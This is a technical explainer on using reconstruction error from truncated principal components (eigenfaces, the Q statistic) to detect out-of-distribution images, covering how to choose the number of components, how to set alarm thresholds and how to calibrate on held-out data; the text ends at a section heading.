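# Reconstruction error from truncated principal components as a detector of distribution shift in vision systems

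## Eigenfaces and the distance from face space

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method for describing data with fewer numbers. It keeps the directions in which a set of examples varies most and discards the rest. If the examples are photographs of faces, each direction is itself an array of pixels that looks like a ghostly face when displayed, and researchers call it an eigenface. An eigenface system approximates a new picture as the average training face plus a certain amount of each eigenface. The approximation is close for a face similar to the training faces, but usually not for a picture of a sofa. The size of the mismatch is called the reconstruction error. It takes little computation to measure, and a large error suggests that the picture is unlike the training data.

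Such a sign is useful because a recogniser that compares every picture with a list of known people always finds a nearest match, even when the picture contains no face. Similarly, any vision system that learns from examples still produces an answer for pictures outside the range of those examples, and that answer may be worthless.

### From pictures to components

A greyscale image of 128 by 128 pixels can be written as a vector of 16,384 brightness values, which is a point in a space of 16,384 dimensions. Most points in that space look like television static. Images of faces occupy only a small part of it because faces share a layout (two eyes, a nose between and below them, rough symmetry). Eigenface methods assume that a flat subspace of few dimensions passes close to all of these images.

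Suppose there are $n$ training images $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The first step is to compute the mean face and subtract it from each image:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j, \qquad \phi_j = x_j - \bar{x}.$$

The second step is to form the covariance matrix,

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \phi_j \phi_j^{T},$$

which has one row and one column for every pixel. Each entry records how far two pixels brighten and darken together across the training set. The principal components are the eigenvectors of this matrix, the directions $u_i$ of length one that the matrix stretches without turning:

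$$C u_i = \lambda_i u_i.$$

The stretching factor $\lambda_i$ is the eigenvalue, which equals the variance of the training data along $u_i$ (Shakhnarovich and Moghaddam, 2011, *Face Recognition in Subspaces*). The first component is the direction of greatest variance, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones.

Truncation means keeping only the first $k$ components. (There are several rules for choosing $k$, and the choice matters a good deal.) To project a new image $x$ onto them, one computes a weight for each component, and the weights then give the reconstruction:

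$$w_i = u_i^{T}(x - \bar{x}), \qquad \hat{x} = \bar{x} + \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i u_i.$$

All the points that one can build in this way, from the mean and the $k$ components, make up the retained subspace. For faces its name is face space. The reconstruction error is the distance between the image and its reconstruction,

$$e(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert, \qquad e(x)^2 = \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2 - \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i^2,$$

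where the second formula is Pythagoras's theorem: the squared distance from the mean, less the part that the components account for. The eigenface literature calls $e$ the distance from face space. Of all flat subspaces with $k$ dimensions, the one that PCA selects leaves the smallest average squared error on the training images, and that average is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues.

*Interactive-Time Vision* (Turk, 1991), a doctoral thesis on face recognition, introduces the geometry with images of only three pixels. Suppose, for example, that the mean image is (100, 100, 100) and that in the training images the first two pixels always brighten and darken together, while the third varies independently. Two components then capture all the variation, $u_1 = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ and $u_2 = (0, 0, 1)$. The image (110, 110, 105) lies 15 units from the mean and has a reconstruction error of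 zero. The image (110, 90, 100) lies slightly closer to the mean, at 14.1 units, but both its weights are zero, so its reconstruction is the mean image and its error is 14.1. Each of its pixel values may be ordinary, but the training images never contain them in this combination. If one keeps only $u_1$, the first image has an error of 5 although nothing is wrong with it, because discarding a component turns some legitimate variation into error.

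For real pictures with 16,384 pixels, $C$ has about 268 million entries. Sirovich and Kirby (1987), in *Low-dimensional procedure for the characterization of human faces*, judged a matrix of this size too large for any computer then foreseeable. They avoided the problem with standard linear algebra, and Girod (2013), in the Stanford lecture slides *Eigenimages*, names the method after them.

Take 16 training images. They cannot vary in 16,384 independent directions. Their deviations from the mean add up to zero, so they span at most 15 directions, and every other eigenvector has an eigenvalue of zero. Now set the 16 deviations side by side as the columns of a matrix $A$. Apart from the factor $1/n$, which rescales the eigenvalues and leaves the directions alone, the big matrix is $AA^T$. The product in the other order, $A^TA$, is only 16 by 16. If $v$ is one of its eigenvectors, then

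$$A^{T}A\,v = \mu v \quad\Rightarrow\quad AA^{T}(Av) = \mu\,(Av),$$

where the second equation comes from multiplying both sides of the first by $A$. So $Av$ is an eigenvector of the big matrix, and dividing it by $\sqrt{\mu}$ gives it length one. The 16 entries of $v$ are a recipe, stating how much of each training face to mix into the eigenface. The work now depends on the number of images instead of the number of pixels.

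With all 15 components, the 16 training images reconstruct perfectly, whatever they depict, so a small error on a training image is weak evidence of anything.

### Compressing faces

Sirovich and Kirby, applied mathematicians at Brown University, wanted a compact description of faces, not a detector. They took 115 photographs of students who were passing by, and deliberately kept the group uniform. All were smooth-skinned white men, and most were undergraduates. They aligned each face by eye, using a cross-hair through the pupils and the line of symmetry, adjusted the camera so that all faces had the same width, and scaled the brightness to a standard level on two patches of cheek. For most of the work, they cropped the pictures to the eyes and nose.

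Sirovich and Kirby reported that about 40 components were enough to reproduce a cropped face to within 3%. Turk and Pentland (1991) gave the error as about 2% in *Eigenfaces for Recognition*, and that figure became better known. Full faces, with hair and background, needed more components for the same accuracy.

Sirovich and Kirby also used 40 components to reconstruct the faces of three people from outside the set. They deliberately photographed one of them in poor light, unlike that of the training pictures, and the error was 7.8%. The other two were women, with errors of 3.9% and 2.4%. Sirovich and Kirby counted even the 7.8% as a success because their aim was to represent faces. For detecting unfamiliar images, the differences between the errors matter more. The error in bad lighting was more than double the 3% for the set itself, but one woman's error was below 3%, even though the training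 pictures were all of men. Three photographs are only weak evidence, but the error may respond strongly to one kind of novelty and hardly at all to another.

### From compression to recognition

Matthew Turk and Alex Pentland, at the MIT Media Laboratory, turned the compression scheme into a recogniser. Turk (2013) recalls in *Over Twenty Years of Eigenfaces* that the problem came from Arbitron, a company that wanted to measure television audiences automatically. A box near the television had to recognise household members and their friends, register new viewers easily, and ignore the family dog on the couch. To ignore the dog, the system needed a way to decide that an image showed no face before trying to identify anyone.

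Turk and Pentland's procedure begins with several pictures of each person, with some variety in expression and lighting. In their example, they use four pictures each of ten people, which gives a 40 by 40 matrix, and keep ten eigenfaces. They project every training picture onto the eigenfaces and average the weights for each person, so that a short list of numbers represents each one.

For a new picture, the system computes the weights and then two distances. The first is the distance from face space, which is the reconstruction error. The second is the distance within face space between the picture's weights and those of the nearest known person. Each distance has its own threshold, and the one on the reconstruction error is an alarm threshold, since the system rejects any picture above it. Because each distance can be small or large, there are four possible cases.

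| Distance from face space | Distance to nearest known person | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | A known person |
| Small | Large | A face, but a stranger's |
| Large | Small | Not a face, although its weights match a known person's |
| Large | Large | Not a face |

Strangers in the second row can later join the list of known people, and the operator can recalculate the eigenfaces to include them. Only the reconstruction error can detect the case in the third row, because it measures the part of a picture that the weights leave out. Seven eigenfaces reduce a picture's 16,384 numbers to seven weights. Changing the picture along any of the remaining 16,377 directions leaves all seven weights unchanged, so an unlimited number of pictures share their weights with any given person, and most of those pictures look nothing like a face. A recogniser that compared only the weights would identify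 all of them as that person.

Turk and Pentland also used the error to find faces in a larger scene. They computed it for the image patch around every pixel and plotted the result as a "face map", in which low values mark likely faces. The Pythagorean formula reduces the computation because the system can skip building the reconstruction. It needs only the squared brightness of each patch and the patch's correlation with the mean face and with each eigenface.

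Eigenface recognition has used reconstruction error to reject unfamiliar inputs from the start. The 1991 system included this check and processed two or three pictures a second. For each picture, it named the person, reported an unknown face, or rejected the picture as not a face. Shakhnarovich and Moghaddam describe this as a "dual use" of subspace methods, because the subspace that represents a class of objects can also be used to detect what lies outside the class.

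### What the 1991 experiments measured

For the test collection, Turk and Pentland photographed each of 16 people under every combination of three lighting conditions, three head sizes and three head orientations, which gave 27 photographs per person and 432 in total. In the paper they count over 2,500 images because the collection holds each photograph at six resolutions, as Turk explains in his thesis.

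They drew training sets from this collection, each with one image of each of the 16 people, all taken under the same conditions, and kept seven eigenfaces. They set an infinite threshold on the distance to the nearest person, so the system assigned every image in the collection to one of the 16 people. It was right about 96% of the time when the lighting varied, 85% when head orientation varied and 64% when head size varied. Guessing would have been right about 6% of the time.

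In a second experiment, Turk and Pentland let the system answer "unknown" and tightened the threshold until every identification it made was correct. At that threshold, the system rejected 19% of the images when lighting varied, 39% when orientation varied and 60% when size varied.

The accuracy figures probably overstate how well the method works. The test images in each experiment included the training images. The background also filled much of each picture and changed little between pictures of the same person, which should have made recognition easier, although it also distorted the eigenfaces. Turk's thesis reports a version of the experiment with the background dimmed and eight eigenfaces, in which the three figures are 88%, 65% and 55%. It is hard to say how much of the drop is due to the background. Turk advises readers to treat the results as qualitative.

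These percentages don't measure how well the detector works. Every image in the collection showed a face, so the experiments left out the distance from face space. Turk expected that including it would raise accuracy, although it would also cause more rejections, but reported no measurement.

The remaining evidence is a face map of one scene, a live system without published rejection rates, and an illustration with three pictures. Two of the pictures are faces, with distances from face space of 29.8 and 58.5. The third is not a face, and its distance is 5217.4, about 89 times the larger of the other two. Turk and Pentland call the numbers "relative measures" and give no unit. Their formula defines a squared distance, so if the printed figures are squares, the third picture is still about 9 times as far from face space as the farther of the two faces.

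The gap is also very easy to produce, because both faces belong to the training set and PCA fits the face space to those images. A fair test would use new people, preferably in other rooms and other light, and compare them with objects that look somewhat like faces. The three pictures show that the distance can change greatly in the right direction, but not how often a given alarm threshold would reject a real viewer or accept the dog.

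### Shift, unfamiliar inputs and the scoring of detectors

An image of a dog differs obviously from a training set of faces, but Turk's later account lists subtler things that push an image away from face space, including noise, a change of illumination or pose, and an object covering part of the face. The reconstruction error might therefore be useful for detecting distribution shift in general, as well as for finding faces.

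Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that learns from daytime images and then runs at night. Other examples are a camera that starts to blur, or more fog than the designers planned for. In these cases, called covariate shift, the images change but the correct answer for each image stays the same. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from semantic shift, in which the labels also change, as when objects of a new kind appear.

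An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a single input from a distribution other than that of the training data. For the television box, a picture of the dog is OOD, and a new picture of a family member in the usual chair is in-distribution. The distinction is not always clear, because a single dark photograph could be the first one taken at night or an unusually dark one from the afternoon.

An adversarial input, unlike an image degraded by fog, has been deliberately altered to make a classifier or detector err. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes adversarial examples as modified inputs that stay similar to the original but change the model's prediction to one the attacker chose. For example, a stranger's photograph might have pixel changes too faint to notice that cause the system to label the stranger as a member of the household. The Arbitron project involved "little concern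 for intentional deception by users", in Turk's words, so resistance to attack was never part of the original design.

Researchers score a detector by running it on in-distribution and OOD inputs and comparing the results. The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches against the share of in-distribution inputs that it wrongly flags as the alarm threshold varies. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that this area is the probability that a random OOD input scores as more unusual than a random in-distribution one, with ties counting half. Suppose four faces have errors of 2, 3, 5 and 9 and three other objects have errors of 4, 8 and 12. The object has the larger error in nine of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Chance gives 50% and perfect separation gives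 100%, a scale that *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) adopted for this problem. Turk and Pentland's three pictures would score 100%, but they provide only two pairs.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but anyone running a detector has to pick one. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, which makes it the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted at that threshold (*In or Out?*, 2023). If the detector accepts 95 of 100 family pictures and 30 of 100 dog pictures, FPR95 is 30%. Lower is better. "Positive" here means in-distribution, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector missed. Other papers, including *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, use "positive" to mean OOD.

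A detector can look much better by AUROC than by FPR95. Karmacharya and colleagues tested their detector on a standard image classifier with eight sets of unfamiliar images. Its average AUROC was 92.4%, the best in their comparison, but its average FPR95 was 26.4%. At a threshold that rejects only 5% of ordinary images, it would still accept about a quarter of the unfamiliar ones.

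## How many components to keep, and when to raise an alarm

A detector based on reconstruction error has two settings: the number of components $k$ and the alarm threshold. In the short paper *Face Recognition Using Eigenfaces*, Turk and Pentland (1991) wrote that they chose the number of eigenfaces "heuristically" from the eigenvalues. They dropped eigenfaces mainly to save computation, and in many tests they kept seven of the 15 available. In their longer, main paper from the same year, they instruct the user to choose a maximum allowable distance from face space but give no method for choosing it.

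They also remarked that a few eigenfaces are enough for identification, because identification doesn't require an accurate reconstruction. That may be true, but a number of components that works well for identification can work badly for detecting shift, because the alarm depends entirely on what the reconstruction leaves out.

### The variance threshold

The usual substitute for choosing $k$ by hand is a variance threshold. The user fixes a share $\tau$ of the training variance and keeps the smallest number of components that reaches it:

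$$\frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_r} \ge \tau,$$

where $r$ is the number of non-zero eigenvalues. Common values of $\tau$ are 90%, 95% and 99%. Some fields go lower: Centofanti (2025), in *Statistical Process Monitoring based on Functional Data Analysis*, a review of methods for supervising industrial processes, gives 70–90% as the usual range.

Capturing the last few per cent of the variance can take many components. *Data-Driven Reduction of External Load Variables in Indoor Team Sports* used a 90% threshold on measurements of athletes' movements. The first two components held 53.7% of the variance and the first five about 78%, but it took 12 to pass 90%. For a reduced-resolution version of the Extended Yale Face Database B, a standard collection of face photographs, 43 eigenfaces reach 95% of the variance.

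The number of components needed also grows with the training set. In a later article on face space, Sirovich asked how many dimensions are needed to represent faces with an average error of about 3%. The estimate was about 100 from the early collection of about 125 faces, and roughly 500 from a later study with more faces. A value of $k$ chosen for one collection therefore can't be assumed to suit another, even if both contain faces.

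The variance threshold controls the average squared error on the training images, because that average is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues. A short calculation shows why. A training image's squared reconstruction error is the sum of its squared weights on the discarded components. Averaging over the $n$ training images gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e(x_j)^2 = \sum_{i=k+1}^{r} u_i^{T}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\phi_j\phi_j^{T}\right)u_i = \sum_{i=k+1}^{r} u_i^{T} C u_i = \sum_{i=k+1}^{r}\lambda_i.$$

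The matrix in brackets is the covariance matrix $C$, and $u_i^T C u_i$ equals $\lambda_i$ because $u_i$ is an eigenvector of length one. A 95% variance threshold is therefore equivalent to requiring that the average squared reconstruction error on the training images be at most 5% of their average squared distance from the mean.

This demand is sensible if the purpose is compression, and *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) describes the method's purpose similarly. A user who compresses images can decide how much loss is tolerable, then use the eigenvalues to work out how many components to keep.

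Detection is a different problem. Suppose that a smear on the lens adds the same pattern $d$ to every image. The average squared error then becomes

$$\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i + \sum_{i>k}(u_i^{T}d)^2,$$

where the second sum runs over all the discarded directions, including those in which the training images did not vary at all. (The cross terms vanish because deviations from the mean average to zero.) The variance threshold fixes the first sum. Whether the detector notices the smear depends on the second, and $d$ appears nowhere in the training data. Two patterns of the same length can contribute everything or nothing, depending on whether they lie in the discarded directions or the retained ones. The eigenvalues contain no information about which way a future shift will point.

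When a detector keeps 40 of 16,384 components, a pattern in a random direction has on average only 0.24% of its squared length inside the retained subspace, so nearly all of it shows up as error. This argument applies to shifts like sensor noise, but not to a change of lighting, which is not a random direction. If the training images already vary in lighting, much of the change may lie along the retained components and so not show up as error.

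### Rules that separate structure from noise

Several other rules place the cutoff where real structure in the data ends and noise begins, instead of fixing a percentage. The simplest uses a scree plot, a graph of the eigenvalues in descending order, and the user cuts where the curve levels off. *Unsupervised machine learning for exploratory data analysis in imaging mass spectrometry* lists this among the easiest and most common methods, and repeats the statistician Ian Jolliffe's judgement that choosing the number of components has no straightforward solution. Dobriban and Owen (2017), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, call the scree test a subjective search for a gap. Two careful users can easily choose different cutoffs when the eigenvalues decline smoothly.

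A more objective rule needs some idea of the eigenvalues that noise alone would produce, and these are larger than one might expect. Take images of pure static, in which every pixel varies independently with a variance of 1. Every direction then has a true variance of 1, and there is nothing for PCA to find. But when $n$ images have $p$ pixels each, a result by Marchenko and Pastur places the non-zero eigenvalues roughly between

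$$\left(1-\sqrt{p/n}\right)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \left(1+\sqrt{p/n}\right)^2.$$

For 400 images of 16,384 pixels, $p/n$ is 40.96 and its square root is 6.4. The non-zero eigenvalues therefore range from about 29 to about 55, and the other 15,985 are zero. The first component appears to have about 55 times its true variance, because PCA searches a 16,384-dimensional space for the directions in which the 400 random images happen to vary most.

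Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn introduced in 1965, corrects for this by estimating the eigenvalues that noise alone would produce in the data at hand. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017) describes the widely used version. This version treats the images as rows of a table, with one column for each pixel. It shuffles each column separately, which preserves each pixel's brightness values but removes its link to the other pixels, and then computes the eigenvalues of the shuffled table. After repeating this a few times, it keeps the first component if its eigenvalue exceeds a chosen percentile of the first eigenvalues from the shuffled tables. It then compares the second component with the second eigenvalues in the same way, and continues until a component fails.

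The version Dobriban and Owen describe uses 19 shuffles by default, and the real eigenvalue has to be larger than the eigenvalue from every shuffle. If the data were pure noise, the real table would be equivalent to the 19 shuffled ones, so its first eigenvalue would be the largest about one time in 20, and the method would keep a first component that doesn't exist.

Parallel analysis works well on simulated data, where the correct number of components is known, given enough samples. *A systematic approach to identify and evaluate missing data patterns and mechanisms* (2020) tested it on data with missing values and found it the best of the methods compared. It recovered the correct number of components at least 95% of the time in all 36 test conditions with samples of 1,000, in 31 with samples of 250, and in only 14 with samples of 100. Image collections often have far more pixels per image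 than images, so the small-sample results are probably more relevant.

Parallel analysis also has a known defect, which Dobriban named shadowing. Shuffling preserves the variance of each pixel, including the part that comes from real structure. If one component is very large, its variance becomes noise in the shuffled tables, which raises the threshold for every later component and makes smaller real components fail the test. Dobriban and Owen mention stock returns that move in parallel as a typical giant component. In face images, overall illumination could have the same effect. Their remedy is deflation, which subtracts each component that passes from the data before testing the next. This lowers the threshold, sometimes too far, so they add a stricter cut-off to compensate. On a large human genetics dataset, they believed that ordinary parallel analysis and their own first two versions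 all kept too many components. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) still lists sensitivity to large signals among the weaknesses of existing versions.

Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, asked a slightly different question. They assumed that the data matrix is a simple signal, built from a few components, plus white noise, meaning independent noise of equal strength $\sigma$ in every entry. They then looked for the cut-off that recovers the signal with the smallest squared error. The cut-off applies to singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues times $\sqrt{n}$. For a large square matrix with $n$ rows and $n$ columns it is

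$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{3}}\sqrt{n}\,\sigma \approx 2.309\sqrt{n}\,\sigma.$$

If the noise level is unknown, the user can take 2.858 times the median singular value instead. Other matrix shapes have other constants.

The largest singular value from noise alone is about $2\sqrt{n}\,\sigma$ for a square matrix, and Gavish and Donoho show that the elbow of a scree plot falls at about this point. Their cut-off is higher, so it rejects some components that are visibly real. Their example is a 100-by-100 matrix, scaled so that noise ends near 2 and their cut-off is 2.309. Its two true signals, of strength 1.7 and 2.5, appear in the data at about 2.29 and 2.90. Someone using the scree plot would keep both, but the optimal cut-off drops the weaker one because noise has distorted its direction so much that including it would add more error than it removes. The gap is wider for 400 images of 16,384 pixels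 with noise of variance 1. The noise eigenvalues then end at about 55, and Gavish and Donoho's formula puts the cut-off at about 88.

The white-noise assumption is doubtful for photographs. The residual left after subtracting a few dozen eigenfaces from a face contains camera noise, but also strands of hair, wrinkles and slight misalignments, which make neighbouring pixels vary together.

None of these rules was designed to detect unfamiliar images. Dobriban and Owen note that different goals can call for different values of $k$, and they list interpreting components, removing noise, and making test statistics more nearly independent. Even if the last two rules worked perfectly, they would only identify which components the training data can support.

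### An alarm threshold from the discarded eigenvalues

Engineers who monitor factories use the same detector on sensor readings and have worked out its alarm threshold in more detail than the eigenface researchers did. They call the squared reconstruction error the Q statistic, or the squared prediction error (SPE).

If in-distribution inputs follow a multivariate normal distribution, the weight on each discarded component is a normal variable with mean zero and variance $\lambda_i$. The squared error is then

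$$Q = \sum_{i>k}\lambda_i z_i^2,$$

where the $z_i$ are independent standard normal variables. If all the discarded eigenvalues were equal, $Q$ would be a multiple of a chi-square variable, the textbook distribution for a sum of squared standard normals. Unequal eigenvalues give a distribution without a convenient formula for its percentiles, so users approximate it.

The statistician George Box's approximation, as Yu and Sun (2012), in *Partial Sliced Inverse Regression for Quality-Relevant Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring*, present it, replaces the sum by a single scaled chi-square variable $g\chi^2_h$ with $h$ degrees of freedom. Write $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$ and $\theta_3$ for the sums of the discarded eigenvalues, of their squares and of their cubes. $Q$ has mean $\theta_1$ and variance $2\theta_2$, while $g\chi^2_h$ has mean $gh$ and variance $2g^2h$. Matching the two pairs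 gives

$$g = \frac{\theta_2}{\theta_1}, \qquad h = \frac{\theta_1^2}{\theta_2}.$$

The alarm threshold at the 95% level is $g$ times the 95th percentile of a chi-square variable with $h$ degrees of freedom, where $h$ need not be a whole number.

Jackson and Mudholkar proposed another approximation in 1979. They chose a power $h_0$ that makes the distribution of $(Q/\theta_1)^{h_0}$ nearly normal, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$:

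$$h_0 = 1-\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{\theta_1\theta_3}{\theta_2^2}, \qquad m = 1-h_0(1-h_0)\,\frac{\theta_2}{\theta_1^2}, \qquad s = \frac{h_0}{\theta_1}\sqrt{2\theta_2}.$$

The alarm threshold on $Q$ is then $\theta_1(m+zs)^{1/h_0}$, where $z$ is the corresponding percentile of the standard normal distribution, 1.645 for 95%. Yu and Sun observe that the two thresholds are close when $\theta_2^2 \approx \theta_1\theta_3$, which they consider uncommon, and recommend Box's. When the two sides are equal, $h_0$ is one third, and Jackson and Mudholkar's formula becomes a standard cube-root approximation to Box's chi-square. This happens when the discarded eigenvalues are all equal, and nearly happens when one dominates the rest.

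Neither formula specifies which percentile to use. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) follows a common practice of setting a warning at 95% and an alarm at 99%. A higher level causes fewer false alarms but more misses, sometimes many more. The MIT Media Lab's *Photobook/Eigenfaces Demo* reports results for a detector that searched face pictures for eyes, counting a low distance from a subspace built from eye images as a detection. At its best setting, it found 94% of the eyes with a false-alarm rate of 6%. With a threshold strict enough to eliminate false alarms, it found 52%.

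### Six eigenvalues

To see how the two settings interact, suppose the data have six dimensions, follow a normal distribution, and have eigenvalues 50, 30, 10, 6, 3 and 1. The eigenvalues sum to 100, so their running totals are also percentages of the total variance: 50, 80, 90, 96, 99 and 100.

A 90% variance threshold keeps three components and discards the three with eigenvalues 6, 3 and 1. Then $\theta_1 = 10$ and $\theta_2 = 36 + 9 + 1 = 46$, so $g = 4.6$ and $h = 2.17$. The 95th percentile of chi-square with 2.17 degrees of freedom is about 6.33, so the alarm threshold on the squared error is $4.6 \times 6.33 \approx 29$. Jackson and Mudholkar's formula gives 29.4.

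Retaining at least 95% of the variance requires four components, because the first three explain only 90%. The discarded eigenvalues are 3 and 1, so $\theta_1 = 4$, $\theta_2 = 10$, $g = 2.5$ and $h = 1.6$. The alarm threshold falls to about 13 under either formula.

Test input A lies 6 units from the mean along direction 5, input B lies 30 units away along direction 1, and input C lies 6 units away along direction 4. The squared error for each input is zero if the detector keeps that input's direction, and the full squared distance from the mean if it doesn't. The table adds two more choices of $k$ for comparison.

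| Components kept | Alarm threshold (squared error) | A: 6 along direction 5 | B: 30 along direction 1 | C: 6 along direction 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54 | 36, accepted | 0, accepted | 36, accepted |
| 3 (90% rule) | 29 | 36, flagged | 0, accepted | 36, flagged |
| 4 (95% rule) | 13 | 36, flagged | 0, accepted | 0, accepted |
| 5 (99% rule) | 3.8 | 0, accepted | 0, accepted | 0, accepted |

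The 90% and 95% rules both flag A. Only the 90% rule flags C, because the 95% rule retains direction 4, and deviations along retained directions don't add to the reconstruction error. Neither rule flags B.

These verdicts have little to do with how unusual the inputs are. Input C is 2.4 standard deviations from the mean along its direction, and about one ordinary input in 70 lies farther out. For input A, about one in 1,900 does. Input B is by far the most unusual of the three, at 4.2 standard deviations, a distance that about one ordinary input in 45,000 exceeds. The detector misses it because its entire deviation lies along a retained component.

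Keeping more components makes the detector more sensitive in the directions it still discards, because each extra component removes some ordinary variation from the error and so lowers the alarm threshold. For example, an input 4 units out along direction 5, with a squared error of 16, passes when the detector keeps three components but sets off the alarm when it keeps four. With two components, the discarded directions contain so much ordinary variation that even A and C pass. With five, the threshold is very low, but the error measures only direction 6.

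If a user knew that a shift would lie along direction $i$, the best choice would be to keep only the components before $i$. The reconstruction error would then include the whole shift, with the lowest alarm threshold that allows this. That choice means keeping four components for A and three for C, so no single $k$ is best for both. A user who doesn't know what the shift will look like has no basis for choosing between the two values.

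The three more principled rules all choose $k = 2$ in this example, and at that value the detector misses A, B and C. A scree plot has its clearest gap after the second eigenvalue, between 30 and 10. If there are many training examples and the six original measurements have equal variances, shuffling them gives six eigenvalues near 16.7, so parallel analysis keeps two components. Gavish and Donoho's cut-off falls at an eigenvalue of about 16, although their theory is for large matrices, so this is only an illustration.

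### Why training images set the threshold too low

The example assumed that the eigenvalues were known. Jackson and Mudholkar assumed the same of the covariance matrix, and considered this reasonable for many applications in quality control. A factory may have thousands of readings from a few dozen sensors. *OperAItor* (2026), a system for running chemical plants, fits its components to 3,040 samples of 42 features, or about 72 samples per feature. It computes both the theoretical 99th percentile and the observed 99th percentile of the training errors, and uses the larger. With so many samples, the training data should be a fair guide to new data.

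An image detector may have far fewer training samples than dimensions, such as a few hundred images in a space of 16,384 dimensions. The errors on the training images then tend to underestimate the errors on new ordinary images, because PCA chooses its subspace to fit the training images. The ideal subspace would be the $k$-dimensional one that best fits the whole population of ordinary images. On the training images, the fitted subspace has an average squared error no larger than the ideal one's, since PCA minimises that error. On new images, the fitted subspace can do no better on average than the ideal one. The ideal subspace doesn't depend on the training sample, so its expected error is the same on both sets. The average error on training images is therefore, in expectation, no higher than on new ones, and it is usually much lower when there are few images and many pixels.

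The images of static show how large the gap can become. Suppose the user trains on 400 of them and keeps 100 components. The 100 largest training eigenvalues average about 49, so they account for about 4,900 of a total variance of about 16,300. By the identity derived earlier, the mean squared error on the training images is the remaining 11,400 or so. The squared error on a new image of static is about 16,300, because the true variance along each component is only 1 and keeping 100 of them barely reduces the error. The components therefore capture 30% of the variance in the training images but only 0.6% in new ones.

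Any threshold taken from the training errors would therefore flag practically every new image, although nothing has shifted. The theoretical formulas have the same weakness when calculated from the training eigenvalues. Box's approximation puts the 95% threshold for this case at about 13,000, and the new images' errors are well above it. One cause is the treatment of zero eigenvalues. *Towards federated multivariate statistical process control (FedMSPC)* (2022) gives Jackson and Mudholkar's formula with sums over only the non-zero eigenvalues calculated from the data. With 400 training images, that leaves out 15,985 directions in which the training images never varied but new images do.

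Real photographs are a less extreme case than static, because their leading components reflect structure that new pictures share, and a few hundred images are enough to estimate that structure fairly well. But the fine detail, which is what ends up in the reconstruction error, behaves more like noise.

### Calibration on held-out images

The alarm threshold is best set on images that were not used to compute the mean or the components. The user splits the ordinary images into two sets, fits the subspace on one, computes the reconstruction errors of the other, and takes a high percentile of those errors as the threshold. Centofanti's review recommends this split, into a training set and a tuning set, to reduce the effect of uncertainty in the fitted model. Its worked example uses 144 voyages of a ferry as reference data, 104 to fit the components and 40 to set the thresholds.

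This method doesn't assume a normal distribution, and its false-alarm rate follows from ranking the errors. Suppose there are 99 held-out images and the threshold is set at the 95th smallest of their errors. A new ordinary image is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and only the top five are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution and however poorly the subspace fits. A poor fit raises the errors of held-out and new images alike, so it reduces sensitivity but doesn't change the false-alarm rate.

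The 5% is an average over the possible draws of held-out images. With 99 images, the actual rate for a given threshold can easily be anywhere from 2% to 9%. With 999, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%. Stricter thresholds need more images. A 99% threshold requires at least 99, so the ferry's 40 voyages would be too few, and with exactly 99 the threshold depends entirely on the single largest error. A 5% rate also means one false alarm for every 20 ordinary pictures, so a camera that runs all day will raise many.

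When held-out images are scarce, one can fit a curve to their errors instead of reading off a percentile. SAS's *The MVPMONITOR Procedure*, the manual for a commercial monitoring tool, gives a version of Box's approximation that uses the mean $\bar{q}$ and variance $s^2$ of observed squared errors in place of the eigenvalues:

$$g = \frac{s^2}{2\bar{q}}, \qquad h = \frac{2\bar{q}^2}{s^2}.$$

If held-out errors had a mean of 10 and a variance of 92, the fitted curve would give the same threshold of 29 as the six-eigenvalue example. The fit uses all the errors, not only the largest few, so it is steadier in small samples. But it again assumes a shape for the distribution, and that assumption matters most in the far tail, where the threshold lies.

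The ranking argument also requires that the held-out images resemble future ordinary images as closely as they resemble each other. A random split often breaks this condition. Turk and Pentland's collection, for example, had 27 photographs of each person, so a random split would put photographs of the same people, in the same room, on both sides. The held-out errors would then be nearly as low as the training errors, and the system would reject many pictures from another room. It is safer to hold out whole groups, such as all the photographs of certain people if the system will be used on strangers, or all the images from certain evenings if it is a television box that will monitor the same family for years.

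Each threshold is also valid for only one value of $k$. In the six-eigenvalue example, moving from three components to four cut the threshold from 29 to 13, and a user who kept the old threshold would have lost most of the added sensitivity. If a user tries several values of $k$ and picks the one that best separates the held-out images from examples of fog, the threshold needs to be set on new held-out images, because the old ones influenced the choice of $k$. Success with fog also doesn't show that the detector will catch other kinds of shift.

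## Unfamiliar images with a small reconstruction error

Calibration on held-out images controls how often a detector flags ordinary images, but it doesn't help the detector flag unfamiliar images whose reconstruction error is just as small. Input B in the six-eigenvalue example, for instance, was very unusual but had an error of zero. Fading or blurring an image can also shrink its error, sometimes below that of ordinary images.

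### Far from the training data with zero error

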